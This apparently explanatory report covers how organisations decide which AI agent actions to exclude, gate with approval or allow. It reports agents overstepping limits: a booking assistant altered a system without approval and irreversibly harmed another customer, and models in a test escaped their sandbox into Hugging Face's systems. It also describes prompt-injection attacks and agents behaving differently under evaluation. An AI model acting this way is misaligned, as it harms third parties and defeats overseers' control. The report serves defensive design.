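# When to Withhold High-Risk Actions from AI Agents and When to Add Controls

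## Exclusion, compensating controls and bounded risk

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a database connection or a payment service. An organisation that deploys one must decide, for each kind of action the tools allow, whether the agent may take it freely, only with added safeguards, or not at all. The problem is older than AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from workplace inspectors, courts and the writers of computer-security standards, who have all dealt with versions of it.

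Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department can read invoices, pay them, and change the bank details the company holds for suppliers. Reading an invoice alters no records, so a mistake there does little harm by itself. A wrong payment may be hard to recover, but the loss is limited to the amount paid. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, but if a fraudster supplied the new details, every later payment to that supplier goes to the fraudster until somebody notices, including payments that employees make by hand. The loss depends on how long that takes, which nobody knows in advance.

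A cautious company might let the agent read freely, let it pay up to some amount, and bar it from changing bank details. Reading, paying and changing details are three action classes, groups of actions that the company treats alike because they have the same kind of effect. Exclusion means removing an action class from what the agent is able or permitted to do. For agents, a compensating control is a safeguard added to offset the risk of allowing an action. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. The hard cases are those, like changing bank details, where the proposed controls sound reasonable but no one can say how much residual risk they leave.

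### What an agent can do and how freely it decides

Exclusion and added controls act on different properties of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions for them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

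An agent's autonomy and its action space can vary independently, as IMDA illustrates with a software-engineering agent. One version has considerable autonomy in a small action space: it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot write to files or access outside systems. Another version has a large action space that includes browsing the web and modifying files, but little autonomy, because it must follow a fixed procedure or get a person's approval at each step.

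Exclusion shrinks the agent's action space. An approval gate, which holds an action until a person permits it, lowers the agent's autonomy but leaves its action space unchanged. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If the accounts agent cannot edit supplier records, its misjudgements about them have no effect. If it can edit them with a clerk's approval, a mistaken edit goes through in full whenever the clerk approves it without looking. IMDA links this risk to automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable so far. It suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject or modify the agent's actions, since a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping.

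The size of the action space also determines what an attacker gains. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed the actions. The agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which on a plain reading would rule out paying invoices as well as changing bank details. IMDA is more permissive and includes a payroll agent among its case studies.

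Exclusion is simplest when the tools are narrow. For example, a company can delete one function from a payment tool. A computer-use agent can do almost anything a person could do with a computer and browser, so the company has to instead restrict the account the agent logs in with.

### Limits in code and limits in text

A company can impose either remedy through a structural limit or an instruction-level limit. A structural limit operates outside the model, through permissions, credentials or code, and the agent cannot override it by choosing to. An instruction-level limit consists only of written directions about what the model must not do.

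| | Structural | Instruction-level |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The agent's account has no permission to edit supplier records | The agent's instructions forbid it to edit supplier records |
| Approval gate | The payment service sends nothing until an employee signs off in a separate system | The agent's instructions tell it to ask an employee before paying |

If a company writes "never edit supplier records" in an agent's instructions but leaves the permission in place, the agent can still edit them. A structural approval gate, which blocks the edit until it is approved, can therefore be safer than an exclusion that exists only in text, even though exclusion sounds stricter.

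IMDA advises organisations to prefer structural limits, especially for higher-risk actions. Its case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal-assistant agent, warns that people can bypass instructions in the prompt and that the agent can "forget" them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives. Outsiders can exploit the same weakness through prompt injection, in which text placed in material the agent reads causes it to follow their instructions. Invoices can contain such text, so reading them is nearly harmless for an agent that can only read but riskier for one that can also pay.

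Structural limits work only when someone can state the forbidden action as a rule. It is easy to write a permission that blocks edits to supplier records, but not one that blocks payments on invoices that look odd. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards can be the most effective choice where fixed rules capture a risk poorly, as with harmful content.

### Where the two remedies come from

The clearest precedent for preferring exclusion comes from occupational safety. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health ranks five ways of dealing with a workplace hazard, from most to least preferred: elimination, substitution (using something safer), engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, administrative controls such as training and job rotation, and personal protective equipment. Elimination comes first because no exposure can occur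 once the hazard is gone. The other four are ranked largely by how much they depend on people. Engineering controls work with little human action, and the best of them also prevent users from interfering with them, while training and protective equipment need constant effort from workers and supervisors.

For agents, elimination corresponds to exclusion. Substitution might mean letting the agent draft a payment that an employee then sends. A structural limit resembles an engineering control, and the agent is the user who must not be able to interfere with it. An approval gate that relies on a clerk's attention is an administrative control. NIOSH also observes that elimination may be simplest and cheapest at the design stage, which is a reason to decide on exclusions before a business process depends on the agent.

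The analogy is imperfect, though, because eliminating a toxic chemical removes the hazard for everyone, while excluding an agent from changing bank details does not. Suppliers still change banks, so a clerk makes the edits instead, and fraudsters deceive clerks too. Exclusion removes the risk that the agent adds but leaves the risk of doing the job some other way. A fair comparison is therefore between the agent under controls and the clerk, rather than between the agent and perfect safety.

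The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the rulebook for businesses that handle card data, allows compensating controls when a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint prevents a business from meeting a requirement as written. The substitute must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence. It must also go beyond what the business already has to do and address any extra risk created by not meeting the original requirement. Finally, it must work now and in future, so a business cannot use it to excuse a task it missed two quarters ago.

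One of the Council's examples shows how strict this requirement is. A business that cannot encrypt administrators' passwords when it sends them across a network is not allowed to offer complex passwords and account lockouts as compensation. Both are good practice and already apply to passwords, but neither stops an eavesdropper from reading a password in transit. By contrast, a business waiting for a vendor's security update may be able to compensate by controlling the route an attacker would take. It could isolate the vulnerable part of its network, let only the necessary devices connect, and monitor all traffic to that part.

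Assessors must re-examine every compensating control each year. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* adds that assessors may not assess a control they helped to design or implement. *All About INFI*, a set of slides by O’Connor and Bloomfield for the Council, rules out business convenience and poor planning as grounds for claiming a constraint.

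The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is somewhat more lenient. Its *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* accepts cost as a reason for using a compensating control instead of a standard one, but NIST still expects "equivalent or comparable protection", a written rationale and an explicit acceptance of the risk. One of its examples is separation of duties, which means splitting a sensitive process so that no one person can complete it. A small organisation without the staff for this may use more frequent audits, targeted training or stronger screening of personnel instead. The example applies closely to the accounts agent, because an agent that reads the invoice, edits the supplier's record and sends the money removes the same separation.

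For AI agents, "compensating control" has come to mean any safeguard that makes a risky permission more acceptable. IMDA's advice to add monitoring or human review where limits are less reliable fits this looser meaning. In the card industry's older usage, a compensating control was judged by whether it was equivalent to the specific requirement it replaced. Often nobody has written down what an agent's approval gate or activity log is meant to replace, so it can't be judged this way. A company can restore some of that rigor by naming the safeguard it would expect if a person did the job, such as two employees confirming any change of bank details by telephone, and asking whether the proposed controls would stop the same frauds.

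### Tolerating what remains

Controls rarely eliminate a risk, so someone has to decide whether the residual risk is tolerable. Risk tolerance is the general level of risk an organisation is prepared to bear, which it sets in advance as part of its strategy. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by an accountable person that a particular residual risk falls within that level. NIST relates each acceptance decision to the organisation's stated tolerance. IMDA also tells organisations to judge whether an agent's residual risk is tolerable, but gives no threshold.

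British safety law has a more developed test, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". It goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides of a mine road secure. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guidance for its inspectors, explains that the employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The employer may decline a safety measure only by showing a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice.

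Under this test, an employer may have to adopt a measure even when its costs exceed its benefits, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not require. The greater the initial risk, the larger the excess the employer must bear. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not. Most decisions fall somewhere between and call for judgement. Inspectors compare the employer's measures with recognised good practice where it exists. Otherwise, as can happen with a new technology, they weigh risk against sacrifice.

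The test concerns workplace safety and does not govern supplier records, but it reveals a difficulty in deciding what agents may do. Showing gross disproportion requires some idea of how large the risk is. If nobody can put an upper limit on the harm from a wrong change of bank details, nobody can show that the cost of leaving those changes to a clerk is grossly disproportionate to it. The presumption in favour of the safety measure then stands, and that measure may be to exclude the agent. HSE also warns against the opposite error of demanding every conceivable barrier. It accepts that harm will sometimes occur even when a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, since only stopping the activity removes the risk altogether.

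### Two ways to bound a risk

HSE treats risk as a two-part concept, the likelihood that a hazard causes harm together with a measure of the harm. IMDA similarly calls risk a function of likelihood and impact. The simplest such function is the product:

risk = likelihood × impact

If one payment in a thousand goes wrong and each error costs £1,000, the expected loss is £1 per payment. An action that goes wrong once in a million times and costs £1 million has the same expected loss, but a small company that would survive a £1,000 error might not survive a £1 million one. Multiplying likelihood by impact lets a low likelihood offset a terrible impact. A non-compensatory rule prevents this by forbidding any action that fails even one condition, such as "we can limit the loss", however well it meets the others.

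A risk is bounded if someone can defend an upper limit on the size of the harm, its probability, or both. The more direct way to bound a risk is an impact cap, a technical limit on how much harm can occur however often the agent errs. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, describes one in IMDA's guidance. Before its payroll agent starts the monthly run, the human-resources director issues a digital credential that sets, among other things, a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware outside the agent checks each action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The ceiling applies whether the agent has miscalculated or followed a malicious instruction. This is the company's own account and includes no test results. The ceiling also covers only the total, so the agent could still divide the money wrongly among employees.

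A limit of £2,000 per payment does not cap the total loss if the agent can make any number of payments, so the company also needs a daily limit. Nor does a spending cap on the agent limit the loss from a change to a supplier's bank details, because the edit itself spends nothing and somebody else may make the later payments. The company would have to restrict those payments, for instance by holding all payments to a new account until someone has telephoned the supplier. Because harm can follow later, it also matters how reversible an action is, meaning how fully, how quickly and at what cost people can undo its effects. IMDA points out that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

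The other route is to bound the probability. Testing the agent and its controls together and counting the failures is sounder than multiplying their separate error rates. If the agent errs on 1% of invoices and a reviewer misses 10% of errors, multiplication suggests that 0.1% of invoices get through with errors. That estimate holds only if the reviewer is no more likely to miss the agent's errors than any others. A convincing forged invoice may fool both the agent and the reviewer. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several controls at once.

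### The rule of three

Suppose the company runs *n* trials and sees no failures. The true failure rate need not be zero, but a high rate would make a clean record unlikely. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that all *n* succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Take as the upper limit the value of *p* at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

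(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Its 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

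With *n* = 300 test payments and no errors, the limit on the failure rate is about 1%, so a company that pays 1,000 invoices a month could still expect as many as ten wrong payments a month. If a structural control caps each payment at £2,000, ten errors cost at most £20,000, and a manager can decide whether that is tolerable. The same 1% applied to changes of bank details gives no maximum loss, because the impact is unknown. The company would have to show instead that failure is extremely rare. Lowering the limit to one in a million requires *n* = 3,000,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 trials a day.

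Even these limits depend on three assumptions, the first of which is that the trials are independent. Three hundred invoices from one supplier, all on the same template, may provide little more evidence than a single invoice, because an agent that reads one correctly will probably read them all correctly.

The test invoices must also be representative of what the agent will meet in use. Testing on ordinary invoices shows little about how the agent handles forged ones, and a fraudster will look for the rare invoice on which it fails. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, in which case the results would be misleading even if the test invoices were realistic.

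Finally, the system must stay the same. A new model version, a reworded instruction or an extra tool produces a different system with its own failure rate. The company must then restart its count of clean trials from zero, unless it has good reason to think the change is irrelevant.

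## An IT help desk's three tiers and the government guidance

Dayos, a Singapore-based business-software company, had to decide what an agent running its IT help desk could do freely, what needed added controls and what to exclude. IMDA published the company's account in version 1.5 of its framework, in May 2026. In 45 days, Dayos replaced ServiceNow, the commercial system it had used to track IT requests, or tickets, with an agent built on its own automation platform. It says the change cut licence fees by $121,000 a year. The agent now reads every internal ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

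Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to place each type in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated (low severity, fully reversible) | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolves the ticket with the user; a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
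| Approval (moderate severity, partially reversible) | 30% | Changes to the categories in the company's accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix; an engineer must sign off before anything runs |
| Excluded (high severity, limited reversibility) | 10% | Releases of software to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The agent handles automated tickets without an engineer. It proposes a solution, the user who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts the solution until the ticket closes. The agent records how it classified each ticket and how confident it was, and the reviewer works from these records. For approval tickets, the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems, identifies the probable cause and writes a summary for the engineer.

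Dayos says the actions in the excluded tier carry too much risk for autonomous execution "at the current maturity of agentic AI". It will reconsider specific actions as safeguards improve and are shown to work in real environments. Its examples include real-time detection of unusual behaviour and agents that verify one another's work.

That explanation rules out letting the agent release software alone, but not letting it prepare a release for an engineer to approve, as it already does with changes to the accounts. Dayos does not say why an approval gate is enough for account changes but not for software releases. A likely reason is that a gate stops only the mistakes the engineer notices, and a missed mistake does far more harm in a software release than in an accounting category. If nobody knows how often engineers miss mistakes, it makes sense to reserve the gate for actions where a missed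 mistake is tolerable.

### What the scores leave open

Dayos gives no error rates, ticket volumes or audit results, so an outsider cannot tell how well the tiers work. It also does not give the scores, the cut-offs between tiers, or the method for combining the three answers.

How the answers are combined could change the result. Suppose a company scores each question from 1 (safe) to 3 (dangerous) and adds the scores. A ticket type that scores 3 for severity, 1 for reversibility and 1 for oversight totals 5, and so does one that scores 2, 2 and 1. Addition puts both in the same tier, whereas a non-compensatory rule could exclude the first on severity alone. The published tiers don't show how Dayos would treat such a case, because severity rises as reversibility falls across all three. The question about human oversight does not appear in the tier descriptions.

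All three questions also concern the consequences of a mistake or the chance of catching it, not how likely the agent is to make one. Leaving out likelihood may be sensible for a new system with no track record, since a company can often judge how bad a wrong security change would be long before it can measure how often the agent would make one. But the tiers are then the same for an agent that rarely makes mistakes as for one that makes them daily.

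Dayos says that errors in the automated tier can be corrected "without any lasting damage". The help desk can reverse the agent's change, but not necessarily its effects. If the agent resets a password for someone impersonating an employee, the help desk can reset it again, but it cannot undo whatever the impostor read or sent. Asking the user to confirm the reset doesn't help, because the impostor is the one confirming. Access requests raise the same problem. They are also similar to the permission changes that Dayos forbids, and the company does not explain how it distinguishes the two.

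How long a mistake lasts depends partly on the audits. "Biweekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks, and a reviewer who checks only some of the tickets may never see a particular mistake. If the reviewer checks 100 automated tickets chosen at random and finds no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate at probably no more than about 3%. On a help desk that automates 1,000 tickets a month, there could still be 30 mistakes a month. Resetting thirty passwords for the wrong people would be a far more serious breach than giving thirty wrong answers to status enquiries, which would be a nuisance, so the company would learn more by sampling password resets separately than by drawing one sample from the whole tier.

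It is also unclear whether the agent's permissions enforce the excluded tier. The agent classifies the tickets, so it might mistake a request to change a live system for a routine one. This would only waste some time if the agent's account has no permission to change live systems, but if classification is the only safeguard, one misread ticket could lead the agent to make the change. Dayos says that the agent does not touch these tickets, which could be true under either arrangement.

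### Drawing the line by platform or by command

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, grades its agents instead of their individual tasks. It assigns each agent one of five levels of agency, based on factors such as what the agent may do, what data it can see and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, and those in the middle go through MSD's established AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels go to the company's enterprise architects, with testing where appropriate.

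For the highest levels, MSD wants software that enforces company policy while an agent is running, in addition to monitoring. The software would sit at the gateway its AI traffic passes through. Monitoring alone may only reveal a forbidden action after the agent has taken it, whereas enforcement can block the action first. MSD was still building this layer when it described it to IMDA, and it intends to finish before it enables higher levels of autonomy. The case therefore shows how a large company plans to order enforcement and greater autonomy, but it provides little evidence of how well the enforcement works.

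MSD also buys software that comes with the vendor's own AI agents. By default, it confines these agents to the vendor's platform. MSD reasons that a vendor will have tested its agent there, but may not have tested what the agent could do across several companies' systems. This differs from Dayos's reason for excluding actions, which is that they could do serious harm. MSD's approach suits cases where the residual risk is unknown, since it requires no estimate of the harm. It does not limit what an agent can do inside the platform, where the agent might still damage every record it can edit. "By default" also implies exceptions, and MSD doesn't say what would justify one.

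The Chinese technology company Tencent sets limits by type of command. Its engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that can plan, write, test and deploy code. The default permissions differ by what the agent is trying to do:

- It can read files without approval.
- It needs approval to edit files, and the approval lasts for one session.
- It needs approval to run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. This approval can be permanent for a project or a command.
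- It needs approval to make network requests.
- Its use of external tools depends on rules that allow the tool, ask the user or deny it. A newly connected tool server also needs a trust check. These tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to other software.

The allow, ask and deny rules for external tools let an agent act freely, require approval first, or block the action. Tencent lets each user or organisation adjust the defaults for a project, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them carefully. A prototype with no access to live systems might permit routine edits, while a project connected to live infrastructure warrants stricter approval. Dayos bars its agent from software releases. Neither company publishes failure rates that would show whether its choice was right for its systems.

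Permanent approval of shell commands looks like the weakest of these defaults, because shell commands can also edit files and the approval outlasts the session. Tencent partly addresses this with monitoring. For example, if a developer has approved a command that downloads documentation, and the agent later proposes a similar command with an added instruction that writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. This protection depends on recognising the new command as suspicious, which is less certain than blocking every command outside a fixed list.

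CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language before the engineer approves them. For a database backup, it might say that it will copy and compress the data and leave the original unchanged. This helps an engineer who cannot easily read the command, but the explanation comes from the same agent that proposed the command. If the agent is wrong about what the command does, its explanation may be wrong too, and the engineer may approve the command because it sounds harmless. IMDA warns in its advice to reviewers that an agent's stated reasoning may not accurately describe why it acted.

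GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, treated exclusion as temporary. When it introduced coding agents in October 2025, it limited them to its own employees and to lower-risk systems, and barred them from connecting to any MCP server. It used that period to set up central logging, test a process for connecting to approved servers from an isolated environment, and have testers attack the safeguards. In the second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published the case, GovTech planned to extend access to other agencies and then to contractors. It also planned to open approved servers gradually, starting with the design tool Figma.

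GovTech's account is more specific than Dayos's promise to reassess, because GovTech lists the controls it built before widening access. Engineers had found constant approval requests tiring, so GovTech also replaced some approvals with a sandbox, an isolated environment where agents could carry out some commands without asking. GovTech does not say what failure rate would have delayed the second phase.

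### Singapore's order of preference

IMDA sets out the general rule behind these cases, which is that any organisation deploying agents should prefer deterministic limits, meaning limits that apply fixed logic. Where a limit is less reliable, the organisation should add monitoring or human review. It should then decide whether the residual risk is tolerable.

Before this rule, IMDA calls for an assessment of whether an agent suits the task at all. The assessment covers the impact of a failure, which depends on factors such as how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can access sensitive data and how reversible its actions are. Unlike Dayos, IMDA also lists factors that affect how likely failure is. An agent that plans its own work, handles complicated tasks or reads material from the open web is more likely to go wrong than one that follows a fixed procedure on internal documents.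 IMDA considers some jobs better suited to conventional software that always follows the same steps.

IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments, rather than automatic exclusion. It also recommends approval for high-stakes decisions and for unusual behaviour, such as a delivery agent choosing a route twice the median distance. If the approval system breaks down, or an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse by default, so the action is excluded until the organisation has made a decision.

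The rule is least helpful at its last step because IMDA does not say what to do when nobody can estimate the residual risk. Its closest advice is about outside suppliers. If a supplier's agent lacks adequate security and control features, IMDA suggests looking for an alternative or narrowing the agent's use, for instance by cutting off its access to sensitive data. An organisation could apply the same reasoning to its own agents and narrow any permission whose risk it cannot estimate, though IMDA does not state this as a general principle.

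The framework is voluntary guidance. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information introduced the first version in January and called it a living document. IMDA says version 1.5 draws on feedback from more than 60 companies, and it invites organisations to contribute more case studies. The case studies are useful examples of how companies reason, but they are largely the companies' descriptions of their own systems.

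### The six agencies' stricter advice

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies start from a more restrictive position in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

They also ask whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. An organisation might reduce or abolish a low-value process instead, which could be less risky than automating it. Abolishing the process is closer to elimination in the occupational-safety sense than barring an agent from the task, because no employee has to do the task either.

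The agencies tell organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. An agent that can give itself new permissions has no fixed action space, so any limit based on its existing permissions is provisional. It is unclear how absolute the ban is, because the same sentence also covers agents that delegate work without approval and ends with an exception for explicit expiry timers and recorded grants. The exception may apply only to delegation, or it may also let an agent give itself a temporary permission that the system records. Dayos's exclusion is broader and covers changes to permissions in general, which also prevents an agent from expanding another agent's permissions and then asking that agent to do the work.

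The agencies recommend requiring a person's approval before high-impact actions. Their examples include system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If an agent asks to delete logs, the system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it.

One of the agencies' hypothetical cases shows why logs get special treatment. A company gives an agent broad access to its devices so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider has no authority over the logs. A person reviewing the request might notice the part about the logs. An agent without write access to the logs could not have carried out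 that part, however the insider phrased it.

The agencies also propose that agents check one another. Several agents could jointly approve a moderate-stakes action, while a high-stakes action would also need a person's approval. Dayos says a similar safeguard might justify reopening its excluded tier. However, the agents' agreement is weak evidence if they share a model and the same information, because a single fault could then mislead them all (common-cause failure).

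Permissions can also go out of date. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent receives broad access when it starts up and keeps relying on that initial authorization. An attacker who compromises a scheduling tool can then use the agent to reach account-management functions that should have required a fresh check. The agencies therefore recommend verifying identity and authority at each request. They refer readers to NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* for such general security practice and list NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* as a further resource. MSD's planned enforcement layer could serve the same purpose if it checks each action as the agent attempts it.

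### "Low-risk tasks only" and approval for high-impact actions

The agencies' advice seems contradictory, because organisations that use agents only for low-risk tasks would not obviously need approval gates for high-impact actions.

A task and the actions taken to complete it can carry different risks. The agencies want human oversight to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk work "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities". For example, tidying a shared folder is a low-risk task, but an agent might delete everything in the folder to finish quickly. On this reading, human oversight is meant to catch actions that nobody expected the task to involve.

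A real case of this kind followed within months. In a statement on 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. Booking a class was low-risk for the user, but the assistant harmed another customer, which suggests that an organisation should ask who else an action could affect before it calls a task low-risk.

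The agencies may also be describing different stages of adoption. They say in their introduction that organisations should only use agents for low-risk tasks, but in their conclusion they recommend deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". They also advise increasing access and autonomy in phases and withdrawing both in response to failures. If low-risk work is only the starting point, organisations will need approval gates later, when agents take on riskier tasks.

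The Australian agency's other follow-up supports this interpretation. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". It recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions", which would make little sense if agents were never to do sensitive work. In the August statement, however, it told individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and did not mention later expansion. The agency may therefore intend a firmer limit for individuals, who seldom have the monitoring and technical staff that a phased approach requires. It has not said so, and neither statement represents the other five agencies.

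The agencies do not say whether "low-risk" means before or after controls. However, they recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility and then choosing safeguards to match, which implies that they mean risk before controls. Counting the controls would undermine the advice. An organisation could call deleting customer records a low-risk task for its agent because an engineer approves every deletion, and almost any task could qualify if the organisation trusted its controls enough.

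The interpretation matters most for the 30% of Dayos's tickets that need an engineer's approval. Dayos rates these as moderately severe, so a strict limit to low-risk tasks would take them away from the agent. Under phased adoption, the agent could keep them if Dayos had first gained confidence on simpler work. Dayos doesn't mention such a stage. It describes a risk assessment before launch, followed by a system that handles every ticket. Some of the automated tickets may not be low-risk either, because access requests and password resets can expose sensitive information.

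The July statement is also relevant to Singapore's preference for deterministic limits. The agency was responding to a test in which OpenAI's models had to solve a cyber-security benchmark inside a restricted environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted internally, used it to help them reach the internet, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test shows that a structural limit is only as reliable as the software enforcing it. A capable agent may find a flaw in the system that checks permissions, even if it cannot get past them by persuasion. The test does not show how OpenAI's products behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

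### Guidance without thresholds

Neither IMDA nor the six agencies set a numerical threshold between tolerable and intolerable risk. IMDA mentions approval for payments "above a predefined amount" but leaves the amount to the organisation. The agencies do not define low risk or high impact by a sum of money, a number of people affected or a rate of failure. Two companies could therefore follow the same advice and reach opposite conclusions about the same action, as Dayos and Tencent do with software releases.

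A single figure would not suit every organisation, because a failure rate that is acceptable for scheduling meetings would be disastrous for payroll, and a £10,000 loss matters more to a small charity than to a bank. But IMDA and the agencies could ask each organisation to write down its own figure before deployment, along with the evidence that would show whether the agent meets it. Dayos could state, for instance, how many consecutive releases an agent must prepare without a serious fault before the company considers letting it carry one out. Without such a figure, the phrase "as safeguards improve" leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time. Good evidence may be hard to get, though, because the agencies consider reliable validation of agents nearly impossible with current methods.

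Singapore's IMDA has since released a starter kit for testing, in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The kit covers identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and continued monitoring and retesting. It includes instructions to examine what an agent does throughout a task as well as its final output. That would matter in a case like the gym booking, where the user got the class, so a check of the result alone might have recorded a success. A related programme has accredited five outside firms to test AI applications, each for specific kinds of testing and for one year at a time.

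The government is also considering stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses, as the minister Josephine Teo announced on 6 October (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). The next day, another minister told Parliament that existing rules already apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to adapt them to greater autonomy (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). By early November, the government was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for wider use (AsiaOne, *'Who answers for AI agents?'*, 2026).

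## Web-browsing agents and the risk of hidden instructions

An agent that browses the web reads text from strangers, some of whom may want to misuse the agent. A product review or an email can contain hidden instructions, known as a prompt injection, and an agent logged in to its user's accounts may follow them with the user's authority. OpenAI and Anthropic both released browsing agents without knowing how often such attacks would succeed in use. Their documents show which actions they withheld, how they enforced the restrictions and which restrictions they later relaxed.

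### Why nobody can state an upper limit

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained in December 2025 why prompt injection is so hard to prevent. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that take commands in a language called SQL. An attacker types part of a command into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs it. Developers can stop this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text, so the database never runs that text as a command.

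A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page as one stream of text and predicts what should come next. Developers can mark the untrusted text and train the model to ignore instructions in it, which makes attacks harder, but the model can still follow them. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruitment tool's model to approve the application. He thinks it very possible that developers will never fully fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

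Even without a guarantee against failure, testing can sometimes put a limit on its probability. Manufacturers can estimate how many machine parts will break by testing a thousand of them, because the parts don't change in response to the test. But attackers can reword an attack until it gets through and then use that version everywhere, which breaks the rule of three's assumption that the test cases are representative.

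Operator, a browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, shows how quickly a measured rate can change. OpenAI's safety report, *Operator System Card* (2025), describes a separate monitor that watches the screen and pauses the agent when it suspects an injection. After testers discovered new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the share that the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. The fast repair is reassuring, as is the low rate of false alarms, with only 46 of 13,704 harmless screens flagged. But the 99% was measured on 77 attacks that OpenAI already had, so the share of new attacks that the monitor would catch is unknown.

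David C therefore recommends planning for attacks that succeed. If a model can call a tool, he says, the developer should consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to that tool. Like IMDA, he prefers deterministic limits on what the system can do. He also endorses the principle, from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model handling text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading email from strangers would then have only the tools its owner would give a stranger.

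He advises that systems that cannot tolerate the remaining security risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". The wording is cautious, and he does not define how much risk is tolerable. Still, his advice suggests an answer to a question IMDA left open, which is what to do when nobody can estimate the remaining risk. An organisation can assume that the attack works and ask whether it could accept the consequences. If it could not, a low failure rate in testing is a poor reason to go ahead.

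### Bank transfers in Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI sorted Operator's possible tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily that harm could be reversed. It did not allow Operator to trade stocks or make banking transactions. Operator needed the user's confirmation to buy goods, send emails or delete calendar events. On email and other sensitive sites, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI also blocked Operator from opening some websites associated with illicit activity.

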